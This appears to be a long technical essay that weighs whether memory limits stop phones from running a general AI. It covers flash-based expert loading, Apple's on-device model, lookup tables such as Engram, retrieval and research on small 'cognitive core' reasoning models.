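A 12 GB phone has about 4 GB free for weights. If an AI needs 59 terabytes, the phone is short of memory by a factor of 15,000, and premise 4 is right by a wide margin. But with Byrnes's figures of 10 GB and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the phone is short of memory by a factor of 2.5 and of arithmetic by a factor of 7, so arithmetic runs out first. If Byrnes is right to cut the arithmetic figure by another factor of 100, memory runs out first again. Premise 4 therefore depends on premise 2 and isn't separate evidence that memory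 is the main obstacle.

Byrnes's two estimates also describe something very different from a language model writing one token at a time. To do 10¹⁴ operations a second with 70 GB/s of bandwidth, a program must do about 1,400 operations per byte it reads, while a 4-bit language model does 4. A vision program can come much closer to 1,400 because it applies the same weights all over an image, and so can a model that follows hundreds of lines of thought at once. If general AI has to think in one long sequence, most of the phone's arithmetic capacity will stay idle, and the AI's speed will depend on memory bandwidth and the heat that reading memory produces.

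## Keeping most of a model outside fast memory

A phone with 12 GB of working memory has about 4 GB free for a model's weights, but it usually has at least 256 GB of flash storage. If the phone could keep the model in flash and load only the weights it needed into working memory, the model could be many times larger than the free memory. How well this works depends on how many weights the phone has to load, and how often.

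### Why experts save bandwidth but not memory

Most of a language model's weights are in its feed-forward blocks, the part of each layer that processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model, such as DeepSeek-R1, splits these blocks into experts, and a router in each layer picks a few experts for each token.

The idle weights still make the model better. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, trained two models on the same 262 billion tokens. Both used 3.8 billion weights per token, but the smaller model had few weights beyond those, while the larger had 26.7 billion in total. The larger model scored 57.4 on MMLU, against 48.6 for the smaller one, and 28.3 on MATH, a set of competition problems, against 15.2. The two would generate text at similar speeds on a device that could hold both, but the larger one takes up 13 GB even at 4 bits per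 weight.

The router in each layer chooses experts based on the previous layer's output, so a phone can't determine which experts to load until it reaches that layer. The next token may need different experts, so the phone must either hold all of them in working memory or keep reading from flash.

Flash is too slow to supply the active weights for every token. For a model with 3 billion active weights at 4 bits each, the phone must read 1.5 GB per token. Samsung rates its UFS 4.0 flash, which many Android flagships use, at up to 4.2 GB/s for long continuous reads. At that speed, the phone would generate 2.8 tokens a second, compared with 47 tokens a second if it read the same weights from working memory at 70 GB/s. The next flash standard, UFS 5.0, reaches up to 10.8 GB/s, which would raise the rate to only about 7 tokens a second.

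A real phone can keep some experts in memory in case the model needs them again. Shams (2026), in *Paging the Experts*, tried this on an iPhone 17 Pro Max with an open model from Alibaba that has 35 billion weights and uses 3 billion per token. The model's 4-bit file is 20.4 GB, far more than the phone's memory. Each of the 40 layers has 256 experts and uses 8, so each token needs 320 experts, and the phone must load 566 MB if none is already in memory. The model ran at 1.8 to 3.2 tokens a second, and the app used at most 2.9 GB of memory in Shams's samples.

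How much it helps to keep experts in memory depends on which ones the phone discards. The usual rule is to discard the expert that has gone unused longest. With room for 303 experts, the phone never found an expert it needed in memory under this rule. The model goes through its layers in order, so it always loaded at least 312 other experts between two uses of the same one, which had been discarded by then. With room for 38 more experts, the phone found the expert it needed in memory 39% of the time. Discarding experts at random achieved 19% even in the smaller space. With a gibibyte of space and perfect knowledge of which experts it would need, the phone would still have had to fetch about a third of them from flash. These figures come from replaying five recorded conversations, so other workloads may differ.

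Flash speed was only part of the problem. In one 512-token run, the app requested 319 GB of weights in about five minutes, or roughly 1 GB/s. The operating system may have supplied some of that from memory, so Shams doesn't treat the rate as a measurement of flash speed. A rough power estimate for a similar run suggests that it used 1.9% of the battery, or about 26,000 tokens per charge. The 1.5-billion-weight model that Tummalapalli and colleagues ran on an older iPhone would have generated about 330,000 tokens per charge.

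### Choosing the weights once per prompt

*LLM in a flash* (2023), by Apple researchers, describes ways to reduce the time a device spends reading weights from flash. In some networks, most of the units in a feed-forward block output zero for any given token, so the device can skip their weights if it can predict which units they are. It also keeps recently used weights in memory and stores related weights side by side in flash, so that it can load them in one long read. PowerInfer-2 (2024) applied similar ideas to phones and read weights from flash while the processor was computing. But the units in most newer models rarely output exactly zero, and skipping them can significantly worsen the model's output.

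In *Instruction-Following Pruning for Large Language Models*, Hou, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead choose the weights once per prompt. A small network of about 300 million weights reads the prompt and scores every unit in the feed-forward blocks of a much larger model. The device keeps the highest-scoring units, and the resulting smaller model generates the entire answer. Both networks are trained together. For much of the training, the program splits text into chunks and uses each chunk to choose the weights for the next.

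They compared a 9-billion-weight model, cut to 3 billion for each prompt, with ordinary models of both sizes.

| Test | Ordinary, 3 billion | 9 billion cut to 3 billion | Ordinary, 9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (average of three tests) | 34.3 | 42.0 | 44.2 |
| MATH | 31.8 | 36.7 | 37.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 61.8 | 65.5 | 67.8 |
| Planning the use of tools | 25.2 | 45.4 | 46.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | 27.3 | 31.3 | 38.6 |

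On maths and coding, the cut-down model closes most of the gap between the small model and the large one, even though the small model was trained on nearly twice as much text. On open-ended requests, it closes only about a third of the gap. This may be because writing a blog post uses a wider range of weights than solving a maths problem, but Hou and colleagues do not settle on a cause.

Which weights a model uses also depends on the subject. Questions about computer science use many of the same weights as coding tasks, while questions about history and law use different ones. In the first layer, though, nearly every subject uses the same weights. Choosing weights once for a whole task worked about as well as choosing them for each question, so a phone could often keep the same weights in fast memory through a long session on one subject.

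Hou and colleagues measured 0.11 seconds for choosing and loading the weights, but they used graphics processors, which have much faster memory than a phone's flash. A phone would take at least the 0.36 seconds calculated above to load 3 billion 4-bit weights, though it would do this once per answer instead of once per token.

### AFM 3 Core Advanced

Apple turned this method into a product with AFM 3 Core Advanced, which it announced in June 2026. The model has 20 billion weights and uses 1 to 4 billion at a time. According to Apple, it works like this:

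1. The whole model stays in flash.
2. When a request arrives, a small block of the network reads it and selects a set of experts.
3. The device copies those experts into working memory and joins them to the "shared experts", which are active for every request and make up a large part of the working model.
4. The combined model writes the answer as an ordinary dense model would. Every so often the small block selects again, and the device swaps in any experts it doesn't already have.

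Apple also fixes the number of active weights in advance for each kind of job. Dictation and Siri's voices use 1 billion.

Apple doesn't disclose how often the model reselects experts. In *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, Julien Simon (2026) traced which parts of which files the system read on a MacBook Pro and put the interval at about 32 tokens. The file of experts takes up 4.95 GB, more than the 4 GB free on a 12 GB phone. It holds 20 billion weights, at almost exactly 2 bits each. Just after a long request, Apple's model and its safety filters took up 2.0 GiB of the Mac's memory, compared with about 15 GiB for an open model of the same class.

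A short calculation shows why the interval matters. Let A be the size of the active weights, s the share of them that the device replaces at each reselection, and R the number of tokens between reselections:

time per token = A / memory bandwidth + s × A / (R × flash speed)

Four billion weights at 2 bits each take up 1 GB. If the phone reads memory at 70 GB/s and flash at 4.2 GB/s, replacing all the weights from flash for every token would limit it to 4 tokens a second. Replacing them all every 32 tokens would raise the limit to 46, and replacing a quarter of them every 32 tokens would raise it to 62. Without using flash, the limit would be 70. Apple hasn't published the share of weights it replaces, but the shared experts always stay in memory, so that share must be well below 100%.

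The engineering works and saves a great deal of memory, but it's harder to tell how much it improves the model. In Apple's tests, listeners gave the model's speech 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.87 for Apple's existing voices, and graders preferred its dictation to the old system's by 44.7% to 17.6%. Both tests compared the model at its smallest setting, with 1 billion active weights, to older speech software, so they don't show how much the other 19 billion weights add when the model answers a question. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* lists benchmark scores among the things Apple left out, along with limits on the length of input and output. Apple promised a technical report with benchmarks by the end of the summer, but doesn't appear to have published one by early December.

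Simon tested Apple's on-device model on 20 maths problems alongside three open models. It used about a third of the energy of the most efficient of the other three, and came last. Twenty problems are too few to show much, but Apple's developer guide also advises against using the model for basic maths, code or logical reasoning.

### Small networks with large tables of knowledge

Core Advanced uses the same kind of weights for everything, and training determines what is stored where. Other designs are meant to separate knowledge from reasoning, so that a small network stays in fast memory and a large store of facts stays outside it.

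Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, sorted 3.2 billion web documents into a tree. The top level has 16 broad groups of related documents, and each group divides into 16 smaller ones, down to 65,536 groups at the fourth level. Each group has its own block of weights, which training changes only when the model reads a document from that group. Once per question, the program finds the groups that best match the question's wording, fetches one block from each level in use, and adds them to the feed-forward blocks of a small network. In the largest version, a network of 1.4 billion weights uses 153 million more, fetched from a bank of 21.1 billion.

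Extra weights and training would account for part of any improvement, so Pouransari and colleagues also gave each network a fixed block of extra weights, equal in size to the fetched ones but unchanged from question to question. The 1.4-billion-weight network scored 51.3% on tests of specific knowledge with the fixed block and 54.9% with the fetched weights. On tests of common knowledge, it scored 64.4% and 64.5% respectively. The fetched weights therefore seem to hold rarer facts, as intended, and the effect is clearest for very rare ones. When asked for the atomic numbers of the elements that its training text mentioned least, the network got 17% right without the fetched weights and 83% with them. When the researchers blocked the best-matching sixteenth of the bank for a smaller network, its score on all the elements fell from 70% to 20%.

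Engram, from DeepSeek and Peking University, retrieves a tiny amount of data for every token. Cheng and colleagues designed it to save the model some routine computation. An ordinary language model needs about six layers to identify "Diana, Princess of Wales" as one person, and its earlier layers represent only "Wales" and then an unspecified princess. Engram converts the last two or three tokens into row numbers in a huge table and reads those rows directly. Unrelated phrases may share a row, so the model compares the retrieved data with its own intermediate results and suppresses anything that doesn't fit.

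In the main experiment, Cheng and colleagues removed 17 of the 72 selectable experts in each layer of their 26.7-billion-weight model and used the freed weights for a table, keeping the total size and the number of active weights the same. The score on MMLU rose from 57.4 to 60.4 and on MATH from 28.3 to 30.7. Although one might expect a table to help most with factual recall, the score on TriviaQA, a quiz, rose by only 1.9 points, while BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles, rose by 5. Cheng and colleagues think reasoning improved more because the early layers no longer have to recognise stock phrases. Results were best when the table had 20 to 25% of the inactive weights, and worse when it had most of them.

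When the table was switched off in a trained model, the model kept only 29 to 44% of its scores on factual tests but 81 to 93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text. This exaggerates how much a model needs the table, because one trained without it would have learned some of those facts in its other weights. The result still suggests that the facts and the ability to use a text are largely in different parts of the model.

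Engram suits slow storage because the row numbers depend only on the text. A device can start fetching the rows as soon as it has the latest token, while the first layers are still running. Cheng and colleagues put a table of 100 billion weights in a server's ordinary memory, outside the graphics processor, which slowed the model by at most 2.8%. LMSYS (2026), a group that develops software for running models, did the same with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and found comparable writing speeds. Both tests used data-centre machines and kept the table in DRAM. *TF-Engram* (2026) keeps the full table on a solid-state drive, with only the common phrases in faster memory.

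The table in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is very large. It has 196 billion weights on top of 552 billion in the rest of the model, according to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*. At 16 bits each, they take up 393 GB. But *Exploiting Native Hardware Heterogeneity* (2026) reports that each token uses just 24 rows of 256 numbers in each of two layers:

2 × 24 × 256 × 2 = 24,576 bytes per token

That is one part in 16 million. A phone with 512 GB of flash could store the table, and 48 small reads per token would hardly slow it down. The model is still too large for a phone because of its other 552 billion weights.

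Google's Gemma 3n, a 2025 family of models for phones, uses a simpler table called per-layer embeddings. The table holds a short list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary at every layer, and the phone reads one list per layer for each token. The smaller Gemma 3n model has about 5 billion weights but needs only about 2 billion of them in the processor's fast memory. Each lookup depends on a single token, so the table can't hold facts about phrases as Engram can. Google doesn't appear to have published a comparison with the same model without the table, so we can't say how much the table helps.

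The next table compares how much each design would read from a phone's flash at 4.2 GB/s.

| Design | Flash read per token | Time per token |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mixture of experts, 3 billion active 4-bit weights | 1.5 GB | 360 ms |
| Shams's model, no experts in memory | 566 MB | 135 ms |
| Core Advanced, 1 GB replaced every 32 tokens | 31 MB | 7 ms |
| Hierarchical memories, 16-bit, one fetch per 500-token answer | 0.6 MB | 0.15 ms |
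| Engram in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 25 KB | probably under 1 ms |

Engram's time is a guess, because flash handles many small reads less efficiently than one long one.

### Looking things up in files

A device can also keep knowledge as ordinary text. In retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and puts them in the prompt, so the model doesn't need to store those facts in its weights. The owner can correct a file without retraining anything, and retrieval works for private documents that no company has trained on. An AI can also easily keep what it learns on the job as notes, since a year's learning at Landauer's rate would add only about 5 MB.

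The drawback is a longer prompt. Suppose the search adds 2,000 tokens of passages. The OnePlus 15 that Cai and colleagues tested would take about 1.4 seconds to process them with a 7-billion-weight model. With Llama 3.1 8B, they would add 262 MB to the key-value cache, so every later token would take about 6% longer to generate. That is fine for one question, but a long job might need dozens of searches.

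Pouransari and colleagues compared retrieval with their learned memories, using the 1.4-billion-weight network.

| Setup | Storage | Arithmetic | Specific knowledge | Common knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | none | 1 | 46.9% | 56.0% |
| With passages from its training text | 70 TB | 2.3 times | 46.1% | 55.8% |
| With passages from Wikipedia | 21 GB | 1.7 times | 49.2% | 55.5% |
| With learned memories | 42 GB | 1.1 times | 52.4% | 59.3% |

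The comparison is somewhat unfair to retrieval, because the network with learned memories had trained on twice as much text and none of these networks had been trained to use retrieved passages. Document quality clearly matters, since searching 70 TB of miscellaneous web pages made the answers slightly worse. Combining retrieval with learned memories worked better than either alone for a network of 410 million weights, which scored 41.6% with Wikipedia retrieval, 44.5% with memories and 45.7% with both.

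Retrieval fails when a model needs the missing knowledge to know what to look up. If a website slows down at two every night, an experienced engineer suspects the backups. A model that has never learned that backups often run at night can search for "website slow at night", but if the useful page is about disk scheduling and mentions neither websites nor night, the search may miss it. Mathematicians have the same difficulty when the theorem they need belongs to a field they haven't thought of. Searching repeatedly helps, because each passage can suggest the next query, but the model still has to recognise the right passage.

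Text is also a poor substitute for skill, so knowledge that a task uses at every step has to be in the weights. A translator who had to look up every word and grammar rule would be very slow, and a model doing the same would fill its prompt with dictionary entries before it finished a paragraph.

Learned memories share part of the first problem, because Pouransari and colleagues' program chooses its blocks from the wording of the question and can miss a subject that becomes relevant only halfway through the answer. The damage seems small, since the network did about as well as it did with no memories, or better, when the researchers deliberately fetched the wrong blocks. Core Advanced deals with the problem by selecting again as it writes.

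### Faster flash and worn-out flash

High-bandwidth flash would make it easier to keep most of a model outside fast memory. It stacks flash chips the way data-centre memory already stacks DRAM. SanDisk announced the idea in 2025 and has aimed for 512 GB and 1.6 TB/s per stack, about 380 times the speed of UFS 4.0. The technology isn't finished, and the specification that *LaFlash* (2026) cites is still at version 0.7. Most of the work on it, such as *Beyond Capacity* (2026), is about data-centre graphics processors.

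*NORmal* (2026) proposes using a different kind of flash as a smartphone's main memory, so that the phone could run models of around 200 billion weights. Heat would still limit how fast the phone could read those weights. Reading from DRAM at 125 GB/s would already use up a phone's 4 watts, and moving a bit from flash usually takes more energy than moving one from DRAM. Faster flash would therefore let a phone hold much larger models or switch experts more often, but not read many more weights per second.

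Flash also wears out, mainly from writing. Each cell survives perhaps one thousand to a few thousand rewrites, depending on the type. Downloading a 5 GB model once a month and then only reading it causes negligible wear, but an AI that keeps learning might wear the flash out. If it rewrote 10 GB of weights every hour, it would write 240 GB a day and use up a thousand rewrites of a 256 GB phone in about three years. If it rewrote a 100 GB workspace every hour, a size Byrnes's false hypotheses might require, the flash would last about three and a half months. Such an AI would have to save its changes in small batches or do most of its learning in working memory.

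### How much of a brain is in use

People don't use most of what they know at any given moment either. Someone who speaks French and plays chess needs neither skill to cook dinner. Even at the highest pulse rate in Carlsmith's range, at least 70% of the brain's synapses receive no pulses in the 0.3 seconds that Byrnes allows for a thought.

Reloading a phone's memory from flash isn't particularly slow by human standards. At 4.2 GB/s, a phone could replace everything in its 4 GB of model space in about a second. It could read 10 GB, Byrnes's estimate of human knowledge, in 2.4 seconds, and 100 GB, his upper bound, in 24 seconds. People often take a few seconds to remember a name, and longer to get back into a subject they haven't thought about for years.

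A brain doesn't have to choose in advance which knowledge to load, because every synapse is already in place. Almost any cue can trigger a memory, including a smell or half a tune. A phone relies on a small selector to predict which knowledge will be useful, and the model can't use the rest until the next selection. Nobody has tested whether such a selector can find the unexpected connections that people make between distant fields.

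Premise 3 was that a phone has only about 10¹⁰ bytes for a model and must reread all the model's weights for each token. Flash storage raises that capacity to between 2.5 × 10¹¹ and 2 × 10¹² bytes, and sparse models don't reread all their weights for each token. Byrnes's 100 GB would fit on an ordinary flagship phone, but the full 59 terabytes is about 30 times the flash in the largest iPhone. A weaker form of the premise therefore still holds if the synapse count is taken literally. Otherwise, the premise becomes a claim about how much of a general AI must be active at once, and 4 GB might or might not be enough.

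The evidence is mixed on whether adding weights outside fast memory improves reasoning as well as knowledge. Pouransari and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Samy Jelassi and colleagues, which found that adding experts kept improving memorisation, but reasoning levelled off if the number of active weights stayed the same. Cheng and colleagues had a similar result when they more than tripled the size of the Engram table. The model got better at trivia, stayed level on MATH and got slightly worse at two of the four coding tests, though they suspect it needed more training. Hou and colleagues' results are evidence against this pattern, because their cut-down model gained most of the larger model's advantage in maths with a third of its weights active. But that model could select weights suited to maths, whereas a bigger table mostly adds things to remember. If Jelassi and colleagues are right,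 flash can give a phone much more knowledge, but working memory will still limit how well it reasons.

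## Whether reasoning can do without stored knowledge

A phone's small working memory would matter less if general reasoning needed few weights and only facts needed many. The phone could then hold a small reasoning network in working memory and look up the facts. In that case, the number of synapses in a brain would be a poor guide to how much fast memory an AI needs.

### Karpathy's cognitive core

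Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, calls such a network a "cognitive core". In a June 2025 post he described a model with a few billion weights that "maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability". Blockchain.News' *The Race for LLM Cognitive Core* adds that the model would always be on and work with the apps on a person's own computer.

That October, Karpathy explained the idea in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The core would keep "the algorithms for thought", the idea of an experiment and whatever else an AI needs to act. It would lose most of its memorised facts, but it would detect when it lacked one and look it up. Karpathy thinks a billion weights could be enough, and that in 20 years people will be able to have a very productive conversation with a model that size. At 4 bits per weight, it would occupy 0.5 GB, an eighth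 of the memory available on a 12 GB phone.

On this view, phones already have enough memory, but we lack a way to train the model. Karpathy blames the training text. He says most web pages are junk, so a model needs a huge number of weights to compress them, and most of those weights do "memory work" instead of thinking. He would use capable models to cut the text down to the parts that teach thinking, then train a small model to imitate a much better one, which is called distillation. He had already outlined part of this plan in a 2024 post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. He wrote that examples of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training data, so models have to get larger before they can get smaller, because only large models can help rewrite the data. He thought that with a perfect training set, even GPT-2, a 2019 model with at most 1.5 billion weights, would be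 strong by 2024 standards, though it might lack some knowledge of chemistry.

Karpathy also thinks that memory hinders reasoning. People are bad at memorising, so they have to look for patterns, whereas a language model can recite a random string after seeing it once or twice. When he was writing a small chatbot program, coding assistants kept trying to restore a standard tool for coordinating graphics processors that he had replaced with his own code. That fits his theory, but a model with the same memory and better reasoning might have noticed that the change was deliberate.

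Patel thought the core would need fewer than a billion weights. He argued that an open model with 20 billion weights already beat the original GPT-4, which he put at more than a trillion, so in ten years the core might need only tens of millions. Karpathy replied that it should take "at least a billion knobs to do something interesting". Neither had a calculation. Karpathy's reason for not going much smaller was that a model that has to look up everything can't think in its head. He would keep a "basic curriculum" of knowledge and leave out the esoteric parts. The minimum size of the core therefore depends on the size of that curriculum.

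### Chess and insect brains

Byrnes, too, thinks people's main advantage over AI is in working out unfamiliar tasks, not in stored facts. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2018 that people are poor judges of how much brain a task requires. Chess seems to use all of a person's intelligence, yet a computation much smaller than an insect's brain can play it far better than any human. Byrnes roughly estimated that AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, probably has fewer than 50 million weights, while a honeybee has about a billion synapses. Christiano thought a mind no smarter than a crow could conceivably outdo people at science if it were designed for that.

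Chess suits small networks unusually well, though. The rules are complete and never change, a program can produce unlimited practice games by playing itself, and AlphaZero makes up for knowledge its network lacks by searching through many possible moves. A scientist has to discover the rules, often from a few expensive experiments. Christiano himself said that science makes better use of human brains than chess does, and that nobody knows how much better.

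### Goedecke's objections

In *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, Sean Goedecke finds the idea of a cognitive core exciting but doubts that the most useful models will ever be brilliant reasoners with almost no general knowledge.

He worries mainly that reasoning may depend on remembered examples. People learn a technique from concrete cases and can apply it more widely only after a lot of practice. If the technique still depends on those cases, deleting them would delete it too. But people forget most of their school exercises and can still do algebra, so they can keep a technique after losing at least some of the examples they learned it from.

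A small model may also be unable to hold the abstract concepts that good reasoning requires. Goedecke cites research by Anthropic which found that a question about dogs activates only a "dog" pattern in a small model, while a large model also has patterns for more abstract ideas such as "animal" or "pet". The comparison is inconclusive because ordinary small models also use weights to store trivia, and a small model without the trivia might have room for better concepts.

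Goedecke's remaining objection is that larger models may always be smarter, so nobody will want small ones. People once said that GPT-3.5 on a phone would be transformative, but by the time small models had passed it, users expected the quality of the latest models in data centres. This may well be right about what people will choose, but it doesn't affect whether a phone can run a general AI, which doesn't have to beat larger models.

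### Do newer models of the same size know more?

If facts and reasoning draw on different resources, better training might improve one without the other. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested this with 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. Many ask when a university, bridge or museum was founded. Others name a computer scientist and ask for the person's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with them. A model can't work out these answers, so it must have stored them.

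Li tested 201 models on the questions and compared scores with size for 93 open ones, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights. Size explained 91% of the variation in scores, and each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points. At that rate, a phone model with 8 billion weights should score about 33 points lower than a model with a trillion. In mixture-of-experts models, the total number of weights predicted scores better than the number active for each token, which suggests the facts are spread over all the experts.

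Li then estimated how much scores rise with a model's release date when its size stays the same.

| Test | Models | Points gained per month at a fixed size |
|---|---|---|
| Li's obscure facts | 100 | 0.13 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.03 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 30 | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 25 | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 1.99 |

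Newer models do much better on hard science questions than older models of the same size, but they don't know noticeably more obscure facts. Their scores on obscure facts rise by 0.13 points a month, which is too small to distinguish from zero. If the number of facts stored per weight had grown as quickly as performance per weight on reasoning tests, which has doubled every 3.5 months, those scores would rise by about 1.3 points a month.

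Li concludes that factual knowledge doesn't compress, but the data don't rule out slow progress. At the top of Li's 95% confidence interval, 0.33 points a month, a model would hold as much factual knowledge as one 1.8 times its size released a year earlier. Li's method also creates part of the correlation between score and model size, because it sorts questions by which of six reference models, from smallest to largest, can answer them, and drops any that a smaller model gets right and a larger one gets wrong. Scores on SimpleQA, which wasn't built this way, correlate with size about as closely, but Li had usable published scores for only ten models.

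Step-by-step reasoning was a poor substitute for stored facts. In 30 pairs of models, one with reasoning and one without, reasoning raised the score by an average of 2.3 points and did not help on the most obscure questions.

So small models haven't become better at reasoning by learning more obscure facts. This supports the idea of a cognitive core but doesn't show that one would work. The newer models know about as much as older ones of the same size, so we can't infer from Li's results how well they would reason if they knew less.

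### Removing memorised text from a model

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, tried removing memories from a model. They reasoned that some changes to the weights make a model slightly worse at predicting nearly all text, because many kinds of text rely on the same machinery, while others ruin one memorised passage and hardly affect anything else. Changes of the second kind have little effect on prediction when averaged over a lot of text.

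Researchers used about 20 million tokens of text to estimate which components of the weights mattered least on average, and removed those components from three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. The model could complete 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages word for word before the edit and 3.4% afterwards. After the edit, it could also complete 16.1% of a set of famous quotations, which the researchers hadn't used to choose their settings. Its other abilities declined much less.

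| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Maths | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edited model kept most common facts, such as a country's largest city, but its score on naming companies' chief executives fell by 78%. The drop in maths is more surprising. In one school problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model had memorised its sums or calculated them with precise mechanisms that few other tasks use. The distinction hardly matters for a phone, because a calculator program takes up almost no memory.

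This is the most direct evidence that logic and recall use partly different weights. It also agrees with Cheng and colleagues' experiment on Engram, in which switching off the lookup table hurt factual recall far more than reading comprehension. But the edited model kept at least 74% of its score on factual questions. It was also a weak reasoner to begin with, scoring 26% both before and after the edit on the computer science questions in MMLU-Pro, most of which offer ten choices. The edit didn't make the model smaller, and Merullo and colleagues expect that further training could bring the memories back. They leave open whether a model specialised for reasoning could have fewer weights.

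Peng, Fang and Sun (2026), in *Digital Metabolism*, trained a model with half a billion weights to forget chosen facts, until it got fewer than 7% of them right. The model then began to write out its steps on school maths problems without being told to, which they interpret as making up for lost recall. However, a model can write out more steps without reasoning any better, and forgetting selected facts is very different from having little knowledge.

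### Puzzle solvers with seven million weights

Another approach is to train a tiny network from scratch on reasoning alone. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes one such network, Samsung's Tiny Recursive Model, whose main versions have 5 to 7 million weights. The model keeps the puzzle, its current answer and a scratchpad of numbers in memory. It runs the same two-layer network six times to update the scratchpad and once more to update the answer, then repeats this cycle many times.

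The table compares it with DeepSeek-R1, which has about 100,000 times as many weights. ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

| Puzzles | Tiny Recursive Model | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | 87.4% | 0% |
| Maze-Hard | 85.3% | 0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 44.6% | 15.8% |
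| ARC-AGI-2 | 7.8% | 1.3% |

The work won first place in the paper awards described in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). But Jolicoeur-Martineau trained a separate network for each kind of puzzle, and the design that did best at Sudoku scored zero on mazes. The networks can't read or write language, and they give only one fixed answer to each question. DeepSeek-R1 had no special training on these puzzles, while the Sudoku network was trained on 1,000 of them, each shuffled in 1,000 ways. Not all large models scored poorly, since Grok-4 got 66.7% on ARC-AGI-1 in Jolicoeur-Martineau's own comparison.

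Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, tested how much different parts of the method contribute to the accuracy of a public version of the network. It scored 40% with its usual method of attempting 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle and taking a vote, but 29% with a single attempt. The repeated passes that give the model its name added little, because accuracy was already 38% after the first pass.

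The network also receives an identifier for each puzzle, which it converts into a list of numbers set during training. With a wrong or blank identifier, its score fell to zero. Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that the list may act as a stored program for that puzzle, which the network merely runs, but they haven't tested this directly. Jolicoeur-Martineau gives a separate list to every altered copy of every puzzle. At 512 numbers per list, 1,000 copies of 960 puzzles would need about 490 million numbers, 70 times the number of weights in the network.

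Like the chess programs, the tiny networks show that a few million weights can be enough to solve hard problems of a known kind. They are weak evidence that a small general reasoner is possible, because someone has to train them on each new kind of problem.

### Language models trained to look things up

By 2026, researchers were building language models that come closer to what Karpathy described. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, had stopped a model from memorising many facts by keeping them in an outside database from the start of training. Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, developed the method further:

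1. Software marks the facts in the training text, such as dates and names.
2. The model learns to predict everything except the marked words. Where a fact should come, it learns to produce a special token that means "look this up".
3. The model's internal state at that token serves as the search query, so it doesn't have to write one out.
4. The database returns a short piece of text, and the model carries on from there.

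The model has only 360 million weights, yet it predicted text better than a model of the same design trained on 40 times as much data. On a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, it matched OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and beat Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each lookup adds only a few tokens, far fewer than pasting whole passages into the prompt would.

Much of this result is due to the database, which has 240 million entries from Wikipedia alone. At 300 bytes each, they would take up 72 GB, which would fit in a phone's flash storage. More important for the cognitive core, the model did only about as well as before on tests of language understanding, even though it no longer had to memorise the facts in the database. Feldman and colleagues don't claim that it reasons better. They have shown that a small model can do without many of its facts, but not that it can use the freed capacity better.

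Savkin, Goncharov and colleagues (2026), in *OCC-RAG*, trained existing Qwen3 models to reason from supplied text. They call the resulting models an "Optimal Cognitive Core" and released versions with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights. They trained them on about 3 million synthetic questions, each with relevant passages, distracting ones and worked reasoning that quotes its sources. Sometimes the passages didn't contain the answer, and the model had to decline. Larger models wrote the questions and the reasoning, much as Karpathy had proposed.

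The resulting models matched or beat general-purpose models two to six times their size on several tests of this skill. On questions whose source text contradicts common knowledge, the smaller model scored 9.5 points higher than an ordinary Qwen3 model nearly three times as big. But the Qwen3 models had already learned many facts before this training. Savkin and colleagues taught them to disregard that knowledge and didn't test models that lacked it. The models also didn't have to find the passages themselves.

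In one example, the source text states that Charles de Gaulle was elected the first US president in 2022, and the question is who the first US president was. The 1.7-billion-weight model outputs "Charles de Gaulle", which counts as correct because the test measures faithfulness to the text. A useful assistant would need enough stored knowledge of history to doubt the text.

### Abilities between fact and reasoning

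Several abilities, such as judging a source and technical judgement, are neither facts nor general methods of reasoning. An experienced engineer can sense that a design will fail under heavy use because it resembles others that did. A rough sense of scale also comes from experience. Someone who wrongly calculates that a bridge needs 40 tonnes of paint can notice the mistake only if they know roughly how much paint a bridge takes.

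Knowing what to look up may also depend on stored knowledge. Feldman and colleagues' model learned to look up the missing detail in a sentence it was already writing. Planning an investigation is harder because the investigator has to decide which questions are worth asking. None of these experiments tests that ability, and Goedecke's worry that reasoning may depend on stored examples is most convincing for abilities of this kind.

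The rules of thumb that experts rely on might still fit on a phone. Suppose an expert uses 100,000 of them in one field, at 100 bits each, for a total of 10 million bits. Allen-Zhu and Li measured a capacity of 1 bit per weight for facts that a model had seen 100 times. At that rate, the rules would need 10 million weights, or 10 MB at 8 bits per weight. A hundred such fields would take 1 GB, a quarter of the space for weights on a 12 GB phone. With a million rules per field, the total would be 10 GB, which is more than that space can hold, but a general AI has to match only one capable adult at a time and could keep the other fields in flash.

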